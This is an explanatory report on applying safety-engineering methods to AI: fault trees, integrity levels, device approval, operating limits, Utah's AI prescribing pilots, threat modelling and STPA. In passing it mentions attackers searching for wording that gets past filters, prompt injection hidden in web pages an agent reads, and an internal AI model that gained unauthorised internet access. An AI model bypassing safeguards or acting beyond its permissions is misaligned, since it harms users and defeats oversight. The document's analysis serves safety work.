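Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a plant would suffer a serious accident. One of its main tools is the fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. Here is a small one with invented numbers, for a reactor whose cooling pumps need electricity:

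- The pumps lose all power if the grid fails **and** the backup fails.
  - The grid fails once in ten years (0.1 a year).
  - The backup fails if both generators fail.
    - Generator A fails to start one time in 100 (0.01).
    - Generator B fails to start one time in 100 (0.01).

When every branch has to fail, the engineer multiplies. If the generators fail independently, the pumps lose power 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. If any one of several causes would be enough, the engineer adds their chances, which is accurate as long as those chances are small.

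But the generators may share a weakness, such as a contaminated fuel supply. Suppose 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both this way is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, five times the chance of two separate failures (0.0001). The total is about 0.0006, so the pumps now lose power about once in 17,000 years. A third generator on the same fuel would hardly help. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi put nearly all of the plant's emergency generators out of action at once.

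An aircraft design can have a low enough total risk of disaster and still fail the FAA's rules because of a failure that could go unnoticed. In an FAA example, one part fails unnoticed four times in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so by the time of the check there is a chance of about four in 1,000 that it has failed. A second part has a chance of 2.5 in ten million of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. The chance of both is one in a billion. Adding the example's other dangerous combinations still gives a total just under one in a billion per flight hour. The design fails anyway, in part because the FAA does not accept a chance above one in 1,000 that a hidden failure of this kind is already present. Without that limit, an aircraft with a low total risk could still often fly one fault away from disaster.

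A fault tree is only as reliable as the failure rates that go into it. Nuclear engineers can look up how often pumps and generators fail, because many similar ones have run for decades, but they have much less data on rare floods or operator mistakes. The FAA likewise considers it infeasible at present to quantify pilot error.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Unlike DO-178C, it assigns a range of failure rates to each of its safety levels.

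| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure gets dangerously high once in ten years, and the factory's owner will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed (0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005), so it has to meet level 3.

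The same calculation shows roughly how reliable the safeguards on the AI assistant from the first section would need to be. The yearly limit for a catastrophe was 10⁻⁷, and one in 100 successful attempts to get dangerous help led to one. The safeguards could therefore let through, on average, only one serious attempt every 100,000 years, however many people tried. That is about 10⁻⁹ an hour, the strictest edge of level 4, and few industrial systems aim for level 4.

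The bands apply most naturally to hardware. For software, IEC 61508 recommends design and testing methods that become more demanding at each level, much as DO-178C does. A supplier who follows all the methods for level 3 has good reason to trust the program, but has not measured how often it fails.

### How medicine approves a device for one purpose

Before selling a medical device in the United States, a manufacturer has to state what the device is intended to do, for which patients, and who will use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence against that statement. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer usually needs clinical trials, and the FDA can refuse approval. For many moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer can take an easier route by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial.

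The FDA has applied this process to AI. In 2018 it authorised a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, without a doctor interpreting the result. The intended use was limited to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and to photographs from a particular camera. In a study of 900 patients, the program correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. These error rates, though far too high for a reactor's shutdown system, were acceptable here because the program's job was to refer people to a specialist, and many of them might otherwise have had no examination.

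Inspectors also visit manufacturers to check how they control design changes, suppliers and complaints. After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, normally within 30 days, and the FDA can order a recall. Doctors may use an approved device for another purpose if they think it right for a patient, but the approval is not evidence that this use is safe.

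### Fixed rules and stated goals

A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must do, such as "fit two independent brakes". A goal-setting rule specifies what the company must achieve, such as "the train must be able to stop safely if any one part fails", and the company must then argue that it has done so. British nuclear licensing relies mostly on goals. DO-178C falls in between, because it sets detailed objectives but lets developers choose how to meet them.

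An inspector can check the two brakes in a minute. Rushby adds that standards collect an industry's experience, so a company that follows one is very likely to build something adequately safe. But standards change slowly, and a general standard may be too strict for one part of a system and too lax for another. The company doesn't have to look for the parts where it is too lax, because its only duty is to satisfy the standard. A goal-setting rule lets the company fit its argument to the actual system, but a poor argument can pass if nobody challenges it properly. An official review found that the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006, was worthless.

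A good rule can lose its value when people forget its purpose. Rushby points out that the level A testing rule, besides demanding thorough tests, forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A company could replace the rule with a new technique that tests the code just as thoroughly and lose both of these benefits without realising. He suggests that standards should include the argument behind each rule.

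Anthropic's policy has both types of rule. Its promise to keep its filters at least as robust as an earlier version is fairly easy to check, but the filters could pass and still be vulnerable to an attack the earlier version never faced. Its recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" about catastrophic misuse would cover the new attack, but it doesn't specify who decides whether the argument is strong. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because the arguments have to change with the system. That seems right for the argument as a whole, but less convincing for matters such as incident reporting, where a fixed rule sacrifices little flexibility and anyone can see whether a company has broken it.

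### Whether the comparison with AI holds

The approvals described here all cover a stated use. The company and the regulator agree on the main hazards, they can consult records of earlier failures, and the regulator can refuse approval. An AI assistant that anyone can use for almost anything does not fit this pattern well.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades on critical systems, accept that the traditional approach is hard to apply to AI. The first five of its eight steps are to describe the system's surroundings, say what it must do, find the hazards, set safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. The developer of a general-purpose model struggles with all five because it does not know where its customers will use the model. The next two steps are to specify how the system works and to verify that it works that way, which is hard for a system that learned its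 behaviour from data. The last step is to make the overall argument for safety, which depends on the other seven.

Language models are harder to verify than aircraft software. Under DO-178C, an engineer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement, but no engineer can point to which of a language model's billions of numbers make it refuse to help with a pathogen. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that developers therefore had to test models from the outside, for example by having experts attack them, and that this gives "very low confidence".

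AI also changes faster than the older industries can write rules. RTCA issued its software standard in 1982 and revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2011. Rushby thinks this pace worked partly because passenger aircraft are fairly similar and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. He also credits experienced companies and thorough investigation of every accident. If he is right, AI companies could copy the standard's procedures exactly and still not get aviation's results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that the conclusions of an AI audit may become misleading "within days or weeks".

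Deliberate misuse may be the biggest difference between AI and these fields. The FAA's list of outside events that engineers should consider includes lightning and bird strikes but leaves out sabotage, which other rules cover. Unlike lightning or a bird, an attacker can look for weak points. Someone who gets past one of an AI system's filters can keep searching for wording that also gets past the next, so multiplying the two failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. The nuclear industry does plan for attackers, by agreeing on a "design basis threat" that its defences must withstand. That works better for a site with fences and guards than for a service that strangers can probe from anywhere.

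Feakins and colleagues reply that much of safety engineering does not depend on the technology. A company can look for hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, reduce the risk and keep watching for trouble whether it makes turbines or chatbots. They complain that work on safety cases for AI mostly asks whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it survived the final tests. For AI, this could mean changing how a company trains a model so that it never becomes good at helping with weapons.

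Despite their doubts, Bloomfield and Rushby think that much of the method carries over. A developer that cannot foresee every use could still analyse a few representative ones in full. Engineers could also put a simpler, well-understood program around the model to check what it does, just as a reactor's protection system monitors a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling the whole core. This works when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A program can easily check whether an AI agent is about to delete a file, but it will have more trouble recognising that a harmless-looking question is part of a plan to make a weapon.

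The objections are strongest against failure probabilities. Nobody has the failure records to put a model's dangerous answers into a fault tree the way an engineer would enter a diesel generator, so a figure of 10⁻⁹ for a chatbot would have no data behind it. The objections are much weaker against the rest of the method. The eye-disease program shows that a regulator can approve software that learned from data when the use is narrow and someone has tested it on the right patients. The pace of software changes is not a complete obstacle either, since a 2022 US law lets makers of medical devices agree with the FDA in advance on changes they may make later without a new application.

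Some of the best safety arguments do not need a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That is a stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similar arguments work for some AI systems. An agent with no means of deleting files cannot wipe a hospital's records, however badly the model behaves. But if the free assistant's model already contains dangerous biological knowledge, its developer has to rely on filters to prevent misuse and on estimates of how often they fail.

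## Stating the use, the setting and the safety requirements

A model's safety depends on its operating context, meaning the users, tasks, tools, permissions and surroundings for which someone claims it is safe. For example, an AI agent that cannot delete files becomes a danger to a hospital's records as soon as someone gives it an administrator's password. The model has not changed, but the argument for its safety no longer holds. Feakins and colleagues accordingly count frontier AI as safety-critical only in some deployment settings.

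### One model in three uses

Suppose three companies build on the same model. One offers a chat assistant, one a coding agent that holds the passwords to a business's servers, and one a service that prescribes medicines.

| | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Prescriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the output | A person reads it | A computer runs it | A pharmacy supplies the drug |
| Harm from a mistake | Someone follows bad advice | Lost data or a failed service | A patient takes an unsuitable drug |
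| Who might catch the mistake | The user | Often nobody until afterwards | A physician or pharmacist |
| Foreseeable misuse | A user asks for help with a weapon | An attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads | A child poses as an adult |

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model misunderstands one instruction in 1,000. In a chat, the user often notices and asks again. The coding agent runs 5,000 commands a day, so it gets about five wrong each day. If one command in 100 can destroy data, the agent makes a destructive mistake about every 20 days (5,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.05 a day).

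The business could take away the agent's permission to delete anything, but that would make the agent less useful. Or an engineer could approve each dangerous command before it runs. If the engineer catches nine mistakes in ten, one gets through about every 200 days. But the engineer would have to check about 50 commands a day, and may stop reading them carefully after three weeks without finding anything wrong.

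None of these differences would show up in a test of the model alone. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a check on one component as enough to judge the whole.

### From a use to a list of requirements

A company can get from a general wish for safety to something testable in five steps.

1. State the intended use and the misuse that anyone could foresee. "Helps people with their skin" is too loose, because it could include diagnosing cancer.
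2. Set the limits of the operating context, including who may use the system, what information it receives, what it can do and who supervises it.
3. List the harms that could follow, including harm from the system refusing to act.
4. For each harm, write a requirement that someone could test, with a figure where possible.
5. Assign each requirement to the model, the surrounding software, the operator that runs the service, or an institution such as a regulator.

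The last step can make the others much easier. A short program that compares each order with a list of permitted drugs is more dependable than a model trained never to propose a forbidden one. It makes sense to use the model only for what simpler software cannot do, such as judging the severity of someone's acne from a photograph.

### Operating limits for self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars call the limits in the second step an operational design domain. The standard definition, from BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), is the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, such as place, weather, time of day and type of road. ASAM, which develops standards for the car industry, gives the example of a system that drives only on four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

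According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the manufacturer then has to show that the car drives safely within the limits, detects when conditions fall outside them, and reaches a safe state when they do, for instance by handing control back to the driver. If the manufacturer cannot show this, it may have to narrow the limits. A company whose car struggles in fog could exclude fog, but only if the car can detect it.

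Regulators now build on this approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a companion proposal that requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs also lists draft guidance on operational design domains and on how the system should perform in normal, critical and failure situations.

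The idea also applies to other AI systems, but some of their limits are harder to check. A car can sense rain, but a prescribing program usually learns that a patient is pregnant only if the patient reports it, and a chat assistant cannot observe what a user intends. Some limits therefore depend on what people report, and the company has to plan for wrong answers.

The safe state also varies with the use. If an acne program stops and refers the patient to a doctor, the patient loses little by waiting. If a program that renews heart medicine stops, the patient may run out of tablets, so stopping is safe only if a person takes over quickly.

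### The Utah acne pilot

Utah began a pilot on 5 October 2026 that is an example of a tightly limited use. The state approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions under physician oversight (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Patients verify their identity, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). They get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes and, if appropriate, a prescription.

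According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe anything taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug. It must block or refer to a physician anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drugs. The state calls these exclusions "hard stops".

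Supervision loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%, along with every reported side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples, but the state and the company both say monthly.

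These three stages are different operating contexts, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are wrong. In the first stage, physicians have a chance to stop all ten. In the third, a 10% sample would contain one of them on average, and the patient might already be using the drug.

This difference was central to the state's dispute with its medical board. An earlier Utah pilot lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it cannot justify a later phase in which the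 AI sends out renewals by itself.

Utah has since changed the test for entering that later phase. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Under the old rule, many good renewals in one group could have loosened supervision of another group that the AI had hardly handled.

Nolla would face the same problem if it widened its service. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to include patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and the company is exploring birth control. Results from adults with mild acne would be weak evidence for extending the service to teenagers and almost none for adding birth control.

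### Turning "prescribe safely" into requirements

The first column of the table comes from the state's published conditions. The second column is illustrative and shows how an engineer might make each condition easier to test.

| What the pilot requires | Illustrative test | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI prescribes only permitted skin treatments | Testers submit 10,000 forbidden orders and the software stops all of them | Surrounding software |
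| The system misses no hard stops | Testers pose as 1,000 excluded patients, some giving contradictory answers, and none gets a prescription | Surrounding software, and the model where it judges severity |
| Physicians agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases | Agreement also reaches 93% for each range of skin tones | Model |
| Patients can reach a physician free of charge at any hour | A physician answers 95 of every 100 requests within 15 minutes | Operator |
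| After a severe adverse event, the operator reports within 24 hours and returns to full physician review | In an unannounced drill, automatic prescribing stops within an hour | Operator, with the state checking |

Companies may propose their own benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the licensing agency have to approve them. Frontier developers mostly set their own thresholds, so in this respect an acne app faces stricter oversight than the models described in the earlier sections.

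The 95% requirement is weaker than it looks. It allows physicians to disagree with one prescription in 20, and it counts a preference for a milder cream the same as a dangerous choice of drug. The separate rule on hard stops covers some of the dangerous choices. Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, so in the pilot it mainly has to repeat that result under supervision. If the AI and the physicians share a mistaken habit, the agreement rate will not reveal it.

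A requirement also has to define what counts toward it. The state expects good results "across hundreds of cases" before a pilot leaves the first stage, yet Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients. One patient might count as several cases, or the company's earlier tests might count. The definition affects how much evidence the company needs.

Sometimes a calculation shows that the system cannot meet a requirement as designed. Suppose the state decided that at most one applicant in 10,000 may be pregnant and receive a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Suppose also that two applicants in 100 are pregnant, and that one in 100 of those does not know it or answers the question wrongly. If the AI prescribes such a drug to each of them, the rate is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or two in 10,000, which is twice the limit even though the software blocked everyone who reported a pregnancy.

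A better model would hardly help, because the missing fact is in neither the questionnaire nor the photographs. Nolla could ask for a pregnancy test, or the state could take drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy off the list. The second option has the regulator meet the requirement instead of the software, and it works even when patients make mistakes.

Better information could also help the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether Doctronic's AI should need access to the health records kept by a patient's usual doctor. It weighed the advantages against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription, and against other protections such as the limited list of drugs. The description of the operating context should record the regulator's decision either way, because a test with full records shows little about an AI that works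 without them.

### When one company trains the model and another deploys it

Utah puts most of the duties on Nolla, the company that offers the service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining its activities in the pilot. Nolla may provide only the services described in its approved proposal, and its terms of use may not exclude liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's output. Every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, and the company must insure itself against errors by the AI or set aside its own funds to cover them.

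The agreement states that it is not an endorsement or approval of Nolla's technology. It waives only state rules, so federal questions remain open. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the program is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began.

Suppose a prescribing company, the deployer, rents its model from a frontier developer. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but never sees the patients. The deployer sees them but cannot inspect the training.

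It is reasonable to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to what each can control. The developer is responsible for the accuracy of what it tells customers about the model, for the security of the weights and for safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The deployer is responsible for choosing a suitable model, setting limits on its use, building the surrounding software and monitoring the results. If the developer warns that the model makes mistakes with photographs taken in poor light and the deployer accepts such photographs anyway, the deployer is at fault. Much of the fault is the developer's, however, if it knew of the problem and didn't disclose it.

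To do its part, the deployer needs several things from the developer:

- the exact version of the model, with notice before the developer changes or withdraws it;
- test results that bear on the use, including failures, and the settings in which the developer obtained them;
- the uses that the developer advises against, and what its filters block;
- faults that other customers have found;
- records detailed enough to reconstruct how the system reached a decision.

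The first item is easy to overlook. Nolla and the state can change the approved proposal only by a written amendment that all parties sign. If a developer replaced the underlying model, a deployer in that position could be running a system that nobody had tested, with an agreement rate measured on the old model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, but a deployer can follow that advice only if it learns of the change.

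The European Union's AI Act makes part of this exchange compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to give documentation of a model's abilities and limits to the companies that build on it. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become legally responsible as the provider of the resulting system.

Deployers also have to pass information back to the developer. Utah requires monthly reports from the companies in its pilots, but those go to the state. Unless the deployer also tells the developer about a fault, a hospital using the same model may discover it only when it affects a second patient.

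### Whether a general-purpose model can be checked use by use

The acne service treats one condition with a short list of drugs, but the developer of a general assistant cannot foresee all its uses. Checking each use separately would therefore work for narrow products but leave out the models that cause the most concern.

One answer is to divide the work by severity of risk. A model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens is present in every product built on it and available to anyone who steals the weights. The maker of an acne app has neither the expertise nor the security clearance to test for it. The developer should therefore check the model for such severe risks once, before anyone builds on it. The risk of prescribing the wrong cream depends on the drug list, the patients and the physicians, so the deployer has to check it in the actual service.

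This division is broadly right, and it also covers harm before release. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to outsiders. A check that began with the customer's use would miss the internal OpenAI model that gained unauthorised internet access.

Ordinary faults can become severe when many companies deploy the same model. Small risks add up across companies, and a single bad update could cause failures at many of them in the same week. No company would see the pattern from its own records, so the developer, or a regulator that receives everyone's reports, has to look for it.

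Permissions can also make an ordinary fault severe. A model that occasionally misreads an instruction is a nuisance in a chat window but could cause a blackout if it controlled a power grid. The developer cannot rule this out by testing the model, so someone has to check any use that gives a model that much control.

The general assistant remains the hardest case. Someone with acne can get advice from a free chatbot without a drug list, a hard stop or a physician. The chatbot cannot issue a prescription, but it can recommend the wrong treatment. Because the developer also deploys it, the developer cannot leave the ordinary risks for a customer to manage.

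A chatbot's developer can still group its uses and start with the most dangerous. Utah's AI office becomes less willing to test a clinical use as the potential harm from a wrong answer becomes more serious and harder to undo, and the developer could sort conversations the same way. It might leave recipe suggestions largely alone but set a measurable limit on how often the chatbot gives a dangerous dose for a common medicine.

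## Threat modelling and hazard analysis

Before a developer can decide how often its chatbot may give dangerous advice, it needs to know how the advice would lead to harm. To address intentional harm, engineers build a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with or to a system, how they might do it, and what would stop them. Engineers also carry out hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system can cause harm, including when nobody intends it. A developer that does only threat modelling may stop the chatbot from helping a poisoner but overlook the risk that an ordinary user copies down a wrong dose from it.

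AI companies took threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, proposed that developers catalogue attackers' techniques, as security teams already do. They separated attacks on a model, such as tampering with its training, from attacks that use a model to harm others. The best existing catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, covered attacks on models, so they recommended doing more to catalogue attacks that use them. They also suggested restricting access to the catalogue, since a full list of ways to misuse AI would help attackers too. They acknowledged that the approach covers only threats from adversaries.

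### The steps of a threat model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes its members' methods in the series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Analysts can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to how AI might help cause it. They can also start from something a model does well and ask who could misuse it. Good threat modelling usually combines the two. For evidence, analysts use expert surveys, forecasts, the history of similar technologies, and tabletop exercises that simulate an attack.

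Suppose the developer of an AI assistant worries that criminals will use it to trick people into transferring money. The developer's analysts would work through seven steps.

1. Name the assets, meaning whatever needs protection. Here they are people's savings.
2. Describe the actors and their resources. The analysts assume 200 criminal groups, each with a few members and little technical skill.
3. Map the routes to harm. A group has to find a target, win the person's trust, obtain a payment and move the money out of the bank's reach.
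4. Find the hardest step on each route. Winning trust takes hours of conversation, which limits how many people a group can approach.
5. Work out what the AI adds at each step, compared with the tools the group already has. An assistant that writes fluently in any language could keep many conversations going at once.
6. List the safeguards along the route, including other people's. The developer can block requests for scam messages, and the bank can delay unusual transfers.
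7. Estimate the residual risk.

### The fraud example in numbers

Suppose that before the assistant existed, each group made 50 attempts a year, 2% of them succeeded, and each success cost the victim $10,000. With the assistant, each group makes 200 attempts and 3% succeed. The developer then adds a filter that blocks 80% of attempts.

| Situation | Attempts that go ahead | Success rate | Successful frauds | Yearly losses |
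|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $2 million |
| With AI and no filter | 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 | $12 million |
| With the filter, if criminals abandon every blocked attempt | 8,000 | 3% | 240 | $2.4 million |
| With the filter, if half the blocked attempts move to another tool that works equally well | 24,000 | 3% | 720 | $7.2 million |

The assistant multiplies losses by six, because the groups make four times as many attempts and each attempt is one and a half times as likely to succeed. If criminals give up when the filter blocks them, losses fall almost to their old level. If half of the 32,000 blocked attempts go ahead with another tool, losses are three times as high as they would be if the criminals gave up.

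The most important assumption is the share of blocked attempts that move to other tools. If half of them move, even a perfect filter leaves $6 million in losses, so the developer gains little by improving it. If all of them move, losses return to $12 million however good the filter is. The developer can test how much its filter blocks, but it would need information from competitors, banks or the police to find out where blocked criminals go. It would also need to know how well the other tools work. If criminals using them succeed only 2% of the time, total losses are $5.6 million instead of $7.2 million.

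Misidentifying the hardest step can make the whole calculation wrong. Suppose that moving the money is harder than winning trust, and each of the 200 groups can move only three payments a year before the banks recover the rest. Annual losses then cannot exceed $6 million (200 × 3 × $10,000). If half the blocked attempts move elsewhere, the groups still obtain 720 payments, more than the 600 they can move, so the filter does not reduce losses. Cutting the limit from three payments to two would reduce them by $2 million.

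Because criminals can switch tools, a developer might argue that its own assistant adds little to the risk, but that depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, with a marginal one, which compares a model with whatever is available now. A developer that uses a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful competitors, but risk can creep upwards under a marginal one. If ten successive models each raise losses by 5% over the one before, no single developer adds much, but together they raise losses by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all compare their models with existing tools.

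### From a threat model to a capability threshold

The developer can now work out its capability threshold. Suppose it will tolerate fraud losses of $4 million a year, twice the level before AI. Each group used to succeed once a year (50 × 2%), so the limit allows two successes per group. The developer therefore needs stronger safeguards once a model can more than double a typical group's successful frauds, whether through more attempts or a higher success rate. It might set the threshold lower, at one and a half times the earlier number of successes, because tests can understate a model's abilities and safeguards take time to build.

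The same threat model shows how effective the safeguards must be. The assistant raises losses to $12 million, so the safeguards have to prevent two thirds of them. A filter that stops 67% of attempts is enough if criminals give up when blocked. But if half the attempts move elsewhere, even a filter that blocks every attempt would not be enough, and the developer would need another safeguard, such as helping banks to spot the payments or persuading other developers to block the same requests.

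Companies seldom publish this kind of reasoning. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. No company set a measurable standard for its release safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through, and none explained in advance why its safeguards would keep the risk within its tolerance. Nine scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled. In the fraud example, a developer that ignored such changes would not notice if the 200 groups became 400.

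### How Anthropic changed a threshold to fit its threat model

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one covers AI that can replace the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could complete the whole project using the model instead of a specialist.

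The new wording is closer to what a threat model should produce, because it specifies the actor, the hardest step and what the AI would have to add. Testers can compare the AI's work with a specialist's more easily than they can decide whether help is "significant".

It also makes the threshold depend on Anthropic being right about the main barrier. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that many smaller barriers together keep such weapons out of reach, that a well-funded state might manage with less eminent scientists, and that a model need not cover the whole project to be dangerous. In the fraud example, analysts sure that moving the money was the only real barrier would ignore an assistant that quadrupled the number of attempts. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that it is uncertain how much weapons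 development might speed up for actors who already have the expertise. The new threshold largely excludes help of that kind, because a team that already has its specialist does not need a substitute.

Anthropic calls the change a clarification. It believes that its past arguments for why a model did not cross the old threshold would also show that the model does not cross the new one. That would be true of any higher threshold, and it leaves open whether a model could cross the old one but not the new one. thezvi calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and the change a weakening of the policy. "Strictly" is slightly too strong, because the new threshold includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old one concerned damage far beyond it. But the new threshold also requires more ability, which probably matters more than the lower harm requirement, since a model that cannot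 replace the specialist stays below the threshold however deadly the weapon would be.

The revision seems not to have affected Opus 4.8, which thezvi understands to be also below the old threshold. But Anthropic could have prevented much of the dispute by assessing its strongest models against both versions.

### Harm without an attacker

An AI that prescribes medicines could injure patients even when no criminal is involved. Engineers often look for such accidents with failure mode and effects analysis. They list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, the effect of each failure and how someone would notice the failure. Many teams then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. A camera that sometimes blurs the patient's photograph might score 6 for severity, 5 for frequency and 2 for difficulty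 of detection, for a product of 60.

The method is quick and finds many ordinary faults, but its scores are rankings, not measurements. A very rare failure that kills the patient could also score 60 (10 × 1 × 6) and so get the same priority as the blurred photograph.

A system can also hurt someone when no part of it has failed. Suppose a patient truthfully answers in January that she is not pregnant, and the AI prescribes a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy. She becomes pregnant in March and orders a refill in April. The questionnaire, the software and the pharmacy have all worked as designed, so an engineer who looks for broken parts may find nothing wrong.

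### STPA applied to a prescribing assistant

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is designed to find such cases. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a handbook in 2018, and engineers use it for aircraft, cars and railways. STPA is based on the idea that safety is a control problem, in which people and machines must keep a process within safe limits. The analysis has four stages, shown here for an invented prescribing assistant similar to the one in Utah's acne pilot.

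The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a drug injuring a patient or a patient's condition getting worse for lack of treatment. They then look for hazards that would lead to these losses in the worst surrounding conditions. One hazard is a patient having a valid prescription for a drug that is unsafe for that patient. The patient may never use the prescription, but the system no longer prevents the injury. The analysts reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, that no patient may have such a prescription.

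In the second stage they map the control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back.

| Controller | What it can do | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| State regulator | Approve, restrict or end the service | The company's reports |
| Company | Change the software, suspend automatic prescribing | Complaints, and how often physicians agree with the AI |
| Physician | Approve, change or cancel a prescription | The patient's answers and photographs, and the AI's proposal |
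| AI | Issue a prescription or refer the patient to a physician | The patient's answers and photographs |
| Patient | Use the drug, stop using it or ask for help | The effect on the skin, and any instructions |

Every controller acts on a picture of the situation, which the handbook calls a process model, and that picture can be out of date. In the table, the AI learns about the patient only before it prescribes, so in April it still relies on what the patient told it in January.

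In the third stage the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the command could be unsafe | The AI issues a prescription | The company suspends automatic prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A patient who needs treatment goes without and is left with scars | The AI keeps prescribing after a patient has a severe reaction |
| Someone gives it and it causes a hazard | The patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe | The shutdown also cuts off patients who need to ask a physician about side effects |
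| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The AI prescribes before a physician has answered its question | The company waits two weeks for the result of an investigation |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | Refills continue after the patient's health has changed | The company restarts the service before it has found the cause |

At this point the analysts ignore how likely each case is and whether a safeguard already exists. This keeps them from dismissing a danger because somebody assumes another team has dealt with it.

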